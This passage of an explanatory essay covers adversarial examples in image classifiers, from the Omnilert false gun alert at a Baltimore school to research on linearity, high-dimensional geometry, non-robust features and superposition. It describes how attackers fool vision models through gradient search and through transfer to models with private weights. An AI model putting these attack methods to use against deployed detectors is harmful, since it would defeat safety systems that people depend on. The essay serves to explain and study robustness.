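Accounts also differ on what the software reacted to. Omnilert blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it. Its spokesperson said that even people who know it isn't a gun mostly think it looks like one. Allen, after police showed him the image, said, "It looked like a bag of chips." The inspector general's report attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified item near his hip or pocket, and concluded that the bag had not triggered it.

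Running the detector on the same frame with the bag edited out, or with a phone in the same hand, would settle this more directly than judging by eye what looks gun-like. People are good at naming a plausible cause, but it may not be the one the network used.

In October 2025 Omnilert told reporters that its system "operated as designed", according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders calling*, and the county's superintendent agreed. After the lawsuit, the company apologized and said that the students' experience "should not have happened". It still defended the design, saying that it sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people because missing a real gun would be the worst possible outcome.

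This is a reasonable defence of the software taken alone. A detector produces a score, and somebody chooses how high the score must be to trigger an alert. A lower threshold catches more guns but also flags more snacks. The same product failed to detect a hidden gun before a deadly shooting at Antioch High School in January 2025. If the software is only a filter that hands doubtful pictures to people, false alerts are an expected drawback.

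The defence relies on people treating an alert as a rough first guess, though, and a principal is unlikely to do that with a picture marked as a possible gun by a system the district bought to find guns. A few weeks after Kenwood, an Omnilert alert brought county police to Parkville High School, where staff relocated students while officers searched and found no weapon, according to WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*.

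Charles County, also in Maryland, installed Omnilert in the same year and sends alerts only to its security team. Jason Stoddard, the district's head of school safety, explained that "Principals are not security experts." He told The Banner that the district had not had any false positives. But he also described contacting parents when a flagged child turned out to be playing with a toy weapon, so he may not count false positives the way Kenwood's critics would.

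A person can see at once that the turtle is a turtle, but at least one trained reviewer looked at the Kenwood image of Allen and also saw a gun. The Kenwood case is therefore poor evidence that neural networks process images in a way alien to people, but good evidence that a wrong label causes harm through the procedures people use to act on it.

### How a good average leaves room for terrible cases

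The inspector general's report gives one of the few figures on Omnilert's overall performance. Staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Even a very accurate detector could easily have a rate that low.

Suppose the software checks one frame a minute from each of 7,000 cameras, or 10,080,000 frames a day. The students' lawyer says the county gets 12 false positives a day. That would be one for every 840,000 frames, so the software would be right about more than 99.999% of frames. Suppose also that a real gun appears once a month and the software always catches it. Staff would get about 360 false alerts for each true one, so about 0.3% of alerts would be real.

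Omnilert's true frame rate is probably different, and so is the number of guns, but the arithmetic works out similarly for any detector that looks for something very rare in a very large number of pictures. According to the lawsuit, the Kenwood alert came with 90% confidence. If scores like that are typical of alerts, and fewer than one alert in a hundred needs the police, the score can't mean a 90% chance of a gun.

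That explains how a good system can fail every day with no attacker involved. An attacker makes the gap between average and worst much wider. If $f(x)$ is the label that the model gives to picture $x$, $y$ is the correct label and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, ordinary and robust accuracy are

$$\text{accuracy} = P\big(f(x) = y\big)$$

$$\text{robust accuracy} = P\big(f(x') = y \ \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x' - x \rVert \le \epsilon\big)$$

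Robust accuracy counts a photo as correct only if the model correctly labels every version of it within the allowed amount of change. If a model labels nine out of ten photos correctly but misreads one allowed version of each of those nine, its accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 0%.

A model has a great many versions of each picture to get right. If an attacker may raise or lower each of a picture's 150,528 numbers by one step out of 255, or leave it alone, there are 3 to the power of 150,528 possible pictures, a number with more than 71,000 digits. Even if the model misread only one in a trillion of them, the attacker would have more targets than anyone could list. Random noise would almost never produce one, but an attacker can find them by following the gradient. This is why Szegedy and colleagues could wreck a network's accuracy with changes far smaller than the random noise it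 tolerated.

So a network can get better at withstanding small worst-case pixel changes without getting better at recognising objects in difficult photos. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a network that other researchers had trained to withstand such changes. It scored 1.68% on the ImageNet-A photos, slightly below the 2.17% of the plain ResNet-50.

The scores in the table above are for networks from about 2021 or earlier, so they are not error rates for the models of 2026 that accept both images and text. Even within that table, a bigger network, a better design and more training photos each helped. Later models, trained on far larger collections of captioned pictures from the web, do much better on ImageNet-A.

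A high score on these photos would still be only limited reassurance. They have been public since 2019, so they may be in newer models' training data. They were also selected because ResNet-50 got them wrong, and a newer model may fail on different ones. Finding those would mean repeating the procedure with the newer model, by downloading a large number of photos, deleting the ones it gets right, and looking at the rest. If a model were right about 99.9% of the 81,413 dragonfly photos, about 80 would remain, as many as the graduate students picked.

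How easily an attacker can engineer an error depends more on access to the model's weights than on the model's age. Attackers can run a gradient search on a current model with downloadable weights as easily as they could on InceptionV3. Many of the strongest models have private weights, so attackers must rely on transfer, which means making an image that fools another model and trying it on the target.

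## Why can a change too small to notice flip the label?

An attacker can follow the gradient to find a tiny change that flips a label, but this doesn't explain why such a change exists for almost every photo when random noise of the same size has almost no effect. Some researchers look for the reason in the patterns that networks learn, including patterns people can't see. Others look for it in the geometry of the space that contains the photos. A photo made of 150,528 numbers is a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions, where distances behave very differently from distances in a room.

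### Many small pushes in the same direction

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples occur because deep networks behave too much like a plain weighted sum. When these examples were new, a common guess was the opposite, that the networks were too irregular, with pockets of wrong labels scattered among the right ones.

Take a score that really is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker may move each input by at most $\epsilon$. The best move is to raise every input that has a positive weight and lower every input that has a negative one, so that each change pushes the score the same way. If the weights have an average size of $m$, ignoring their signs, the score moves by

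$$\epsilon \, m \, n$$

Suppose the photo has 150,528 inputs, the average weight is 0.01, and the attacker moves each input by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. Each input contributes about 0.00004, but together they shift the score by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. In a softmax, raising one score by 5.9 multiplies that label's odds by about 366, so a label that started at 1% ends at about 79%.

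If the attacker moves every input by the same amount but tosses a coin for each direction, most of the pushes cancel. The typical shift is then $\epsilon \, m \sqrt{n}$ (if all the weights are the same size), or about 0.015. Choosing the directions well makes the shift $\sqrt{n}$ times larger, or 388 times here. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 inputs and weights of the same size, well-chosen directions would produce a shift of only 0.12.

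Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that popular deep networks stay close to a weighted sum because that makes them easy to train. They tested the idea with an attack that treats the network as if it were linear. The attack computes the gradient once and moves every input value by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. If networks were highly irregular, one straight step would seldom work. On MNIST, a collection of 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, they moved each value by a quarter of its range, which leaves the digits readable. A deep network misread 89.4% of the altered digits, and a classifier with a single layer of weighted sums misread 99.9%, so the weakness doesn't require depth.

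The linear account also offers a reason for transfer. If the direction of the change matters most, and networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, then a direction that fools one network should often fool another. Goodfellow and colleagues gave adversarial digits made for the deep network to the single-layer classifier. When both classifiers were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, out of nine possible wrong digits. A very different kind of network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to stored examples, matched the deep network's wrong digit 54.3% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues said their hypothesis did not explain all the errors.

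Linearity is probably only part of the answer. If a network were linear over the whole distance an attacker moves, one big step would be the best possible attack. But attacks that take many small steps and recompute the gradient each time work better, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. A network whose only nonlinear operation is replacing negative numbers with zero is made up of many exactly linear pieces. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the pieces on the straight line from a photo to its adversarial version and found that the line crosses many of them, packed more densely than in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear account. The finding does rule out a network that is exactly linear around each photo, but it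 is weaker evidence against the idea that small pushes add up, because neighbouring pieces can have similar slopes.

The bigger gap is that the average weight need not be 0.01. Suppose someone enlarges a photo by replacing each pixel with a 2 by 2 block of identical pixels. The photo now has four times as many inputs, but a classifier that averages each block needs weights only a quarter as large, so the attacker's best shift is the same as before. Having many inputs makes a large shift possible, but it doesn't explain why training produces weights that allow one. Tanay and Griffin suggest that the boundary between two labels tilts along directions in which real photos hardly vary, until it runs very close to the photos. Training on real photos would do little to correct that tilt.

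### Would any classifier have this problem?

Some mathematicians and computer scientists have made a stronger claim, that in high dimensions adversarial examples exist whatever the classifier.

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used a task simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network must classify each point by its sphere. They trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. Then they ran a gradient search confined to the sphere, so that the correct answer could not change. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the search found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18, much less than the 1.25 between the closest two of 10,000 random points. In fewer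 than 100 dimensions, the same search found no mistakes.

They also proved a limit that holds for any model on this task. If the model is right on a share $p$ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest mistake is at most roughly

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a share $p$ of a bell curve lies below. For 99% accuracy it is 2.33, so in 500 dimensions the nearest mistake is about 0.10 away. If the model errs only once in 10 million points, the distance is still only about 0.23. This happens because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface is close to its equator, wherever one draws the equator. Even if all the mistakes sit in one patch around a pole, the patch has to reach almost to the equator to cover 1% of the surface, and then it is near everything else.

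The limit applies only to a model that makes some mistakes. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simple network that squares its weighted sums, and it learned to separate the spheres perfectly when they gave it new points throughout training. When they limited it to a million training points, 325 of the 500 numbers that define its boundary were wrong. It still had adversarial examples, although they estimated its error rate at about one in 10²⁰.

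On digits, the limit is too loose to explain what real networks do. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of mistakes that covered 1% of MNIST digits and was, on average, 6.59 away from a digit. An ordinary network got 0.7% of digits wrong, but its mistakes were only 1.3 away on average, so its error rate would have allowed it to be about five times as robust.

In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), Shafahi, Huang and colleagues proved a result that applies even to a classifier that makes no mistakes. The simplest example uses pictures of pure noise, in which every value is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose a classifier labels each picture "light" or "dark" according to whether its average value is above 0.5. With 150,528 values, the average typically differs from 0.5 by only 0.0007, about a fifth of one step on a 255-step scale. Brightening every value by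 a single step therefore turns practically every dark picture into a light one. Shafahi and colleagues showed that every other way of dividing up the space has the same weakness, however complicated the boundary.

Their theorem assumes that the classifier gives a label to every possible picture and that the label in question covers at most half of them. It also assumes that the pictures in the class aren't too crowded together. The crowding is measured by $U$, the highest density the class reaches anywhere, which is 1 if its pictures are spread evenly over the whole space. With a small correction from Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, the theorem says that a picture from the class is either already misclassified or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance $\epsilon$, with a probability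 of at least

$$1 - U \, \frac{e^{-\pi \epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

For noise, with $U = 1$ and $\epsilon = 1$, this comes to 99.3%. A Euclidean distance of 1, spread evenly over 150,528 values, changes each by less than one step out of 255.

Unlike noise, photos have neighbouring pixels that usually match, and their average brightness varies widely, as between a beach and a cellar. $U$ rises extremely fast as a class's pictures crowd into a smaller part of the space of possible images. If every value in a class of pictures used only half of its range, $U$ would be 2 to the power of 150,528. The theorem would then guarantee nothing until the attacker could change a typical value by about 47% of its full range, which would ruin any picture. Shafahi and colleagues also found that their guarantee is weak when the attacker's budget limits the largest change to any one value, as it does in many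 attacks.

Shafahi and colleagues tested whether having more dimensions makes images easier to attack by enlarging MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones. They proved that the best possible classifier is exactly as hard to fool on the enlarged digits if the allowed change, measured by Euclidean distance, grows in proportion to the image's width. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way were still much easier to fool on the large digits, which they attributed to the training. They then compared digits enlarged to 3,136 values with CIFAR-10 photos, which have 3,072. The photos were far easier to attack, so the variety of the images mattered more than their size. They called the question in their title, "Are adversarial examples inevitable?", "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance.

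### The counterexample of human vision

Human vision is a reason to doubt that the problem is unavoidable. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) observed in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that people classify photos well despite small changes, so the impossibility theorems can't apply to photos as they stand. They proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class of pictures is concentrated in a tiny part of the space, whose share of the total volume shrinks exponentially as dimensions are added. If the classes are concentrated in this way and also lie well apart, a robust classifier does exist, but the proof doesn't provide a way to train one.

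Measurements suggest that photos are packed too tightly for the theorems to guarantee that a small change can flip the label. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated how spread out real image collections are and concluded that the geometry was "not the sole reason" for the weakness of existing classifiers. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues fitted the smallest box around all the pictures in a class, aligned with the directions in which the pictures vary most. The box's share of the space shrank at least exponentially with the number of inputs. With these volumes, the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives a guaranteed probability below zero, which is no guarantee. The researchers had only a few hundred to a few thousand original photos per class, and got to at least 30,000 by flipping, cropping and compressing them. The boxes therefore probably miss much of the variety in real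 photos, but the volumes are so small that the conclusion would hold even if they were far off.

The same group still found that attacks get easier as images get larger. They took photos of seeds and food and images from ten AI image generators, shrank each image to four sizes, and trained separate networks for each size, 192 in total. They then measured the average squared change per pixel value that an attack needed to fool the most robust network on 90% of the images. As the images grew from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, this change fell by a factor of about 6 for the food photos and more than 20 for the generated images. An attack aimed at a particular wrong label, like the turtle's "rifle", needed roughly two to four times the squared change of an attack that accepted any wrong label. The images show the same things at every size, so the content can't be the cause. Malekzadeh Goradel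 and colleagues leave open whether the cause is geometry, the way photos are distributed, or the design of the networks.

Changes designed to fool networks can also slightly bias human judgments. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two nearly identical versions of a photo and asked which looked more like, say, a cat, when the photo showed something else. One version had a change designed to make networks see a cat, and the other had the same change flipped left to right as a control. With unlimited viewing time, people chose the first version a few percentage points more often than chance. The changes ranged from 2 to 16 steps out of 255. The participants could still see what the photo really showed, so their bias was much smaller than the networks' errors.

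Nobody can compute a gradient through a person, so nobody has measured how people would do under the strongest possible attack. Direct comparisons between people and models use cruder changes. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) laid semi-transparent geometric patterns over photos, and people beat every model. With the pattern at half strength, the best models missed about 13% of the photos that people got right. This shows that people are better at recognizing objects behind a visible pattern, which is a different skill from ignoring pixel changes of one step in 255.

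### How much of the space a network calls "cat"

The theorems ask how real photos are spread through the space. Salvatore and colleagues, in March 2026, asked instead how many of all possible pictures a network would confidently call a cat. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a label as the set of all inputs to which it gives that label with high confidence, usually above 90%:

$$\{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}$$

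Here $D$ is the number of values in a picture and $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives label $c$ for picture $x$. Nobody can list such a set, so they sampled it. They began with a picture of random noise and followed the gradient until the network gave the label "cat" a probability above 90%. They repeated this many times, each time with new noise.

To estimate how many dimensions the samples take up, they used the participation ratio. One finds the directions in which the samples vary, with the variance $\lambda_j$ along each, and computes

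$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If the samples vary equally in three directions, the result is 3. If the variances are 10, 1 and 1, the result is 144 / 102, or about 1.4, because most of the variation is along one line.

| Pictures | Network | Dimensions of what it confidently calls one label | Dimensions of real photos with that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (3,072 values) | Standard network | about 3,060 | about 10 |
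| CIFAR-10 (3,072 values) | Most robust networks | about 250 | about 10 |
| ImageNet (150,528 values) | ResNet-50 | more than 130,000 | about 20 |

A second method, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave about 20 dimensions for the real CIFAR-10 photos and at least 500 for the standard network. The network had 94.78% accuracy on ordinary test photos and 0% robust accuracy. The pictures it confidently called cats looked like television static to a person. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, behaved similarly. Its sets for the caption "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters each had more than 135,000 dimensions.

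A set with that many dimensions should pass close to almost any picture. Salvatore and colleagues illustrated this by replacing the perceptual manifold with a simple solid shape, an ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions, placed at random in the space of pictures. The average squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2$$

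where $R$ is a typical radius. The first term counts the directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6, so each missing direction adds 1/6. The second term is the remaining gap in the directions the ellipsoid does cover, and it vanishes if the ellipsoid is wide enough. With $D = 3{,}072$ and $d = 20$, the squared distance is about 509, almost as far as one random picture is from another. Salvatore and colleagues simulated ellipsoids of every dimension, and the squared distance fell to about 50 when $d$ reached 3,072. The formula itself gives about 11 for the same radii, so it is only rough at that end.

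Both figures are too large to account for real attacks. The standard CIFAR-10 budget lets an attacker change each value by up to 8/255, a squared distance of at most about 3. So the ellipsoid shows why more dimensions bring a different label closer, but not that the label comes close enough for an unnoticeable change to reach it. There is more direct evidence from actual networks. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) found, across several designs and datasets, that boundaries lie near natural images in large subspaces of directions, so an attacker doesn't need to find one particular direction.

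Salvatore and colleagues then tested their idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of which other groups had trained to withstand attacks. The higher a network's robust accuracy, the fewer dimensions its perceptual manifolds had. The squared distance from random noise to the manifold was about 600 for the networks whose manifolds had the fewest dimensions and fell towards zero for those with the most. None of the networks had been trained to reduce the number of dimensions.

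In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the manifolds for "deer", "dog" and "horse" had only 80, 133 and 140 dimensions, and some pictures sampled from them were recognisable as those animals. But even in the most robust networks, the manifolds averaged about 250 dimensions, compared with about 10 for photos. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that robustness will remain unsolved until networks' categories are as narrow as people's.

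Robust networks still categorize pictures differently from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 pictures, each of which made two robust ImageNet networks confidently disagree, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four networks used matched the people's choices about half the time. That result mostly follows from the design, because when two networks disagree between two labels, exactly one of them matches the person. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

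The correlation across the 18 networks doesn't establish that having many dimensions makes a network easy to fool. Training a network to withstand attacks could lower both its vulnerability and its number of dimensions, with neither causing the other. The two measurements also overlap, because if a network is easy to fool, the search that starts from random noise reaches "cat" after a tiny change and returns a sample that is still almost entirely noise. Noise varies in all 3,072 directions, so the sample set will too. A high participation ratio therefore partly reflects how short the search was.

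The participation ratio also measures how widely samples are spread, not how much space the set fills. A set of 3,072 images, each black except for a different single value, has a participation ratio of 3,071 even though it consists of isolated points. The comparison with people is unequal, because Salvatore and colleagues compared everything a network would call a cat with existing photos of cats. People would also recognize a cat in a drawing, or in a photo with light grain all over it, and that grain can vary in every direction at once.

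A more direct test would be to train networks to have fewer dimensions, without showing them any adversarial examples, and see whether they become harder to fool. Salvatore and colleagues measured existing networks, so their results can't show whether this would happen.

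## Is the network making an error, or using real patterns that people cannot see?

The slope of a network's scores and the width of its categories help explain why a tiny change can lead to a wrong label, but not what the change adds to the picture. It may add nothing meaningful and only move the image to a spot where training happened to leave a wrong answer, which researchers call a bug. Or it may add a faint pattern that people can't see but that does go with the wrong label in ordinary photos. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom, two of the four people who wrote the turtle paper, ran an experiment with four other MIT researchers to distinguish between these possibilities.

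### Accurate but fragile patterns

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, use the word "feature" for any function that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. Suppose there are only two labels, with $y = +1$ for cat and $y = -1$ for dog, and the feature $f$ averages zero over all pictures. The feature is useful if

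$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] > 0$$

which means that its value tends to be positive for cats and negative for dogs. It is also robust if this still holds after an attacker has made the most damaging change $\delta$ that the budget allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second.

Suppose each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture is on average one step (out of 255) higher for cats than for dogs, but varies by about 20 steps between photos for other reasons. A single value then barely helps to tell cats from dogs. If the values vary independently, though, their average varies by only about 20 / √3,072, or 0.36 steps, so a classifier that compares this average with the midpoint between cats and dogs is right about 92% of the time. If an attacker darkens every value in the cat photos by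 one step, the classifier gets only about 8% of the cats right. Pixels in real photos don't vary independently, so real non-robust features must be subtler than overall brightness.

Ordinary training lowers the loss with whatever patterns are available, so it does not favor an ear over a faint difference in shading that predicts the label equally well.

### The relabelling experiment

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photos contain such patterns by building a training set that looks like nonsense to a person:

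1. Train an ordinary network on the CIFAR-10 photos.
2. Choose a new label for each training photo. In one version the choice is random. In the other a fixed rule moves every class to another one, so that, for instance, all dogs become "frog".
3. Use the gradient to change each photo slightly until the network gives it the new label. The Euclidean budget was 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about two steps out of 255 per value if spread evenly.
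4. File the altered photo under the new label.
5. Train a second network from scratch on the altered photos alone.
6. Test it on ordinary, unaltered photos with their correct labels.

They did the same with a simplified ImageNet that has only a few broad labels.

| What the network trained on | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photos | Accuracy on ordinary simplified ImageNet photos |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photos, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
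| Altered photos, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photos, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The second network had never seen a correctly labelled frog, except by accident in the random version. Only the small change that had pushed the first network towards "frog" linked the second network's training photos to that label. If the change had exploited a quirk of the first network, the second would have learned that quirk, which would not have helped it recognise real frogs.

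The fixed rule makes the test harder because a network could fit that training set by learning what dogs look like and answering "frog", and it would then get ordinary dog photos wrong. The second network's accuracy of 43.7% means that it learned a good deal from the faint patterns, even though the visible ones also predicted its training labels.

Later experiments have reproduced the result. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna et al., 2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with the fixed rule. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe et al., 2026) ran the random-label version on five collections of small medical images. The second network reached 59.2% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%.

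Non-robust features could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, which Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed to similar weights. If the photos themselves contain faint patterns, different networks will tend to learn the same ones, and a change that disturbs a pattern will affect them all. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on relabelled photos made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned the most from those photos were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This fits the explanation, though five designs is a small sample.

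### What else could the second network have learned from?

A small change to an image can also add a trace of a visible pattern. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. No small change can flip it. But random relabelling removes any connection between the feature and the new labels, so raising its value slightly in every picture newly labelled "cat" creates a weak connection that a network can learn. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found that such leaks could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the random version. Mouton and colleagues used random labels, so part of their accuracy may come from the same leak. The fixed rule controls for this, because the visible patterns there point firmly to the wrong label.

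In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a model on unaltered photos whose labels were all wrong, and it still did well on ordinary test photos. Wallace sees the relabelling experiment as a special case of one network learning from another's errors. If the first network labels a horse on grass "frog" because of the green, the second can learn from that mistake that green goes with frogs. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this restates their own hypothesis, since a network could learn nothing useful from the errors unless they involved patterns that work on ordinary photos. The reply seems right, although Wallace's result makes the original finding less strange.

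Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that the patterns are useful only to networks that learn from labels, and not to networks trained in other ways. This makes little practical difference for a classifier like InceptionV3, which learned from labels.

### Adversarial examples with no pattern in them

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can avoid the shared patterns altogether. Nakkiran trained eleven networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, each from a different random start, and attacked one of them, $f$. The search looked for a picture that $f$ would give the target label $y_t$ while the other ten, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, still gave it the correct label $y$:

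$$\min_{x'} \; L(f, x', y_t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, and each value could change by at most 8/255. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule.

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Also fools a newly trained network | Accuracy on ordinary photos after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

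The 2.5% accuracy is far below guessing because the second network learned the visible patterns instead. It gave 75.9% of the ordinary test photos the label that the rule assigns to their class, such as "frog" for a dog. The standard attack and Nakkiran's attack fool the original network about equally well, but only the standard one adds patterns that another network can use.

Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile pattern to find. The pictures are all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple weighted sum can separate black from white even if an attacker changes every pixel value by almost half of the range. A ResNet-18 was trained on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of them, including the wrong labels. A change about ninety times smaller then changed its answer on nearly every test picture. The same network had been robust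 after a single pass through the data, and it became fragile by fitting the wrong labels.

Engstrom and colleagues accepted all this. They said they had never meant that adversarial examples can't be bugs, only that fixing the bugs wouldn't be enough. They added that Nakkiran's examples, which neither transfer between networks nor help a network trained on them to classify real photos, strengthen the link between transfer and real patterns. Nakkiran's objection to their definition is harder to answer. One can take any robust feature and add a term that is zero on every real photo but changes sharply on altered ones. The resulting feature is useful and non-robust, but its fragility doesn't come from any pattern in the data. The definition therefore can't show that photos contain fragile patterns, and the evidence for that has to come from the relabelling experiment.

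### How many are bugs?

Nakkiran made bugs on purpose, which leaves open how many an ordinary attack produces. Crawford and colleagues estimated this in January 2026. For each network they attacked, they trained four more copies from different random starts and averaged the copies' outputs. Their measure compares the average output for the original photo, $\tilde f(x)$, with that for the altered one, $\tilde f(x')$:

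$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\, \tilde f(x')\big)}{\text{average } JS \text{ between ordinary photos with the two labels}}$$

$JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how different two sets of probabilities are. A value near 0 means that altering the image hardly changes the copies' outputs, so the alteration exploits a flaw in the attacked network alone. A value of 1 means that the copies' outputs for the altered dog differ from those for the original as much as their outputs for a real frog do.

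An example counts as a bug in the table if the measure is below 0.10. The table covers an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights where the loss stays low even if the weights shift slightly.

| Largest change per value | Ordinary training: accuracy under attack | Ordinary training: bugs among successful attacks | Sharpness-aware: accuracy under attack | Sharpness-aware: bugs among successful attacks |
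|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

Most successful attacks on the ordinary network were bugs at the smallest budget, but almost none were at the standard budget of 8/255. The exact shares depend on the cutoff, and using 0.01 instead of 0.10 makes bugs 23.1% of the first row.

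Sharpness-aware training removed many of the bugs but had little other effect. The smallest change that disturbed the patterns shared by the copies averaged about 0.013 per value, the same as with ordinary training. It averaged about 0.051 after adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, made anew at each step, with their correct labels.

Small changes to an image also tend to undo bugs. Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to the altered photos. Examples from a standard attack kept the wrong label 95.1% of the time, while 85.7% of those made by Nakkiran's method went back to the correct label. The turtle's texture still fooled the network when the angle and light changed, so it was probably not a bug of this kind. When the network gave the turtle a wrong label other than rifle, it was often another type of gun,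 which would also fit a pattern that is actually associated with guns in ImageNet photos. This is only an inference, since the relabelling experiments used small pixel changes instead of printed textures.

The measure assumes that anything shared by five networks of the same design comes from the data, but some of it could come from the design. Crawford and colleagues expect the assumption to fail for some designs and datasets. They also think that bugs and pattern-based examples probably lie on a continuum.

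### Too many features in too little space

A network that uses a great many faint patterns has limited room to represent them. Each layer passes on a list of numbers, and researchers often treat a learned feature as a direction in the space of such lists. If the list has 20 numbers, only 20 directions can be at right angles to each other. To represent more features than that, the network has to let their directions overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This is called superposition. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that ResNet-18 needs superposition for its labels alone, because it computes 1,000 scores from 512 numbers. InceptionV3 computes its scores from 2,048 numbers, so its labels don't force any overlap, though its other features may.

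The overlap does little harm on ordinary photos, where few features are active at once. Suppose 100 features share 20 dimensions and every pair overlaps by 0.2, which is about the minimum possible. If a photo activates one feature at strength 1, each of the others shifts by 0.2, and the network can learn a threshold that ignores shifts that small. But an attacker can shift 99 features by only 0.05 each, raising or lowering each one so that its overlap increases the hundredth. That adds 99 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.99 to the hundredth feature, so the network treats it as fully present. Small changes to many pixels add up in the same way.

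Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found that small networks' vulnerability to adversarial attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained 30 toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by changing how often each feature was present, because a network packs in more features when they rarely occur together. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where features settle into opposite pairs. When Gorton and Lewis trained the networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs, superposition fell.

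For evidence from a real network, they tested ResNet18 models trained on ImageNet. Nobody can count a real network's features directly, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to rebuild a layer's numbers from a few active features at a time. They reasoned that rebuilding is harder when more features overlap. Layers from the adversarially trained models were easier to rebuild. A many-step attack also raised the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351 per image, but a one-step attack barely changed it, to 128.

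Gorton and Lewis admit they have no way to control superposition in a real model. They showed that making ResNet18 robust changes a rough indicator of superposition, but couldn't reduce the superposition and see whether the network became harder to fool. They conclude that superposition is at least one cause of the network's vulnerability and possibly the main one, which is more cautious than their title.

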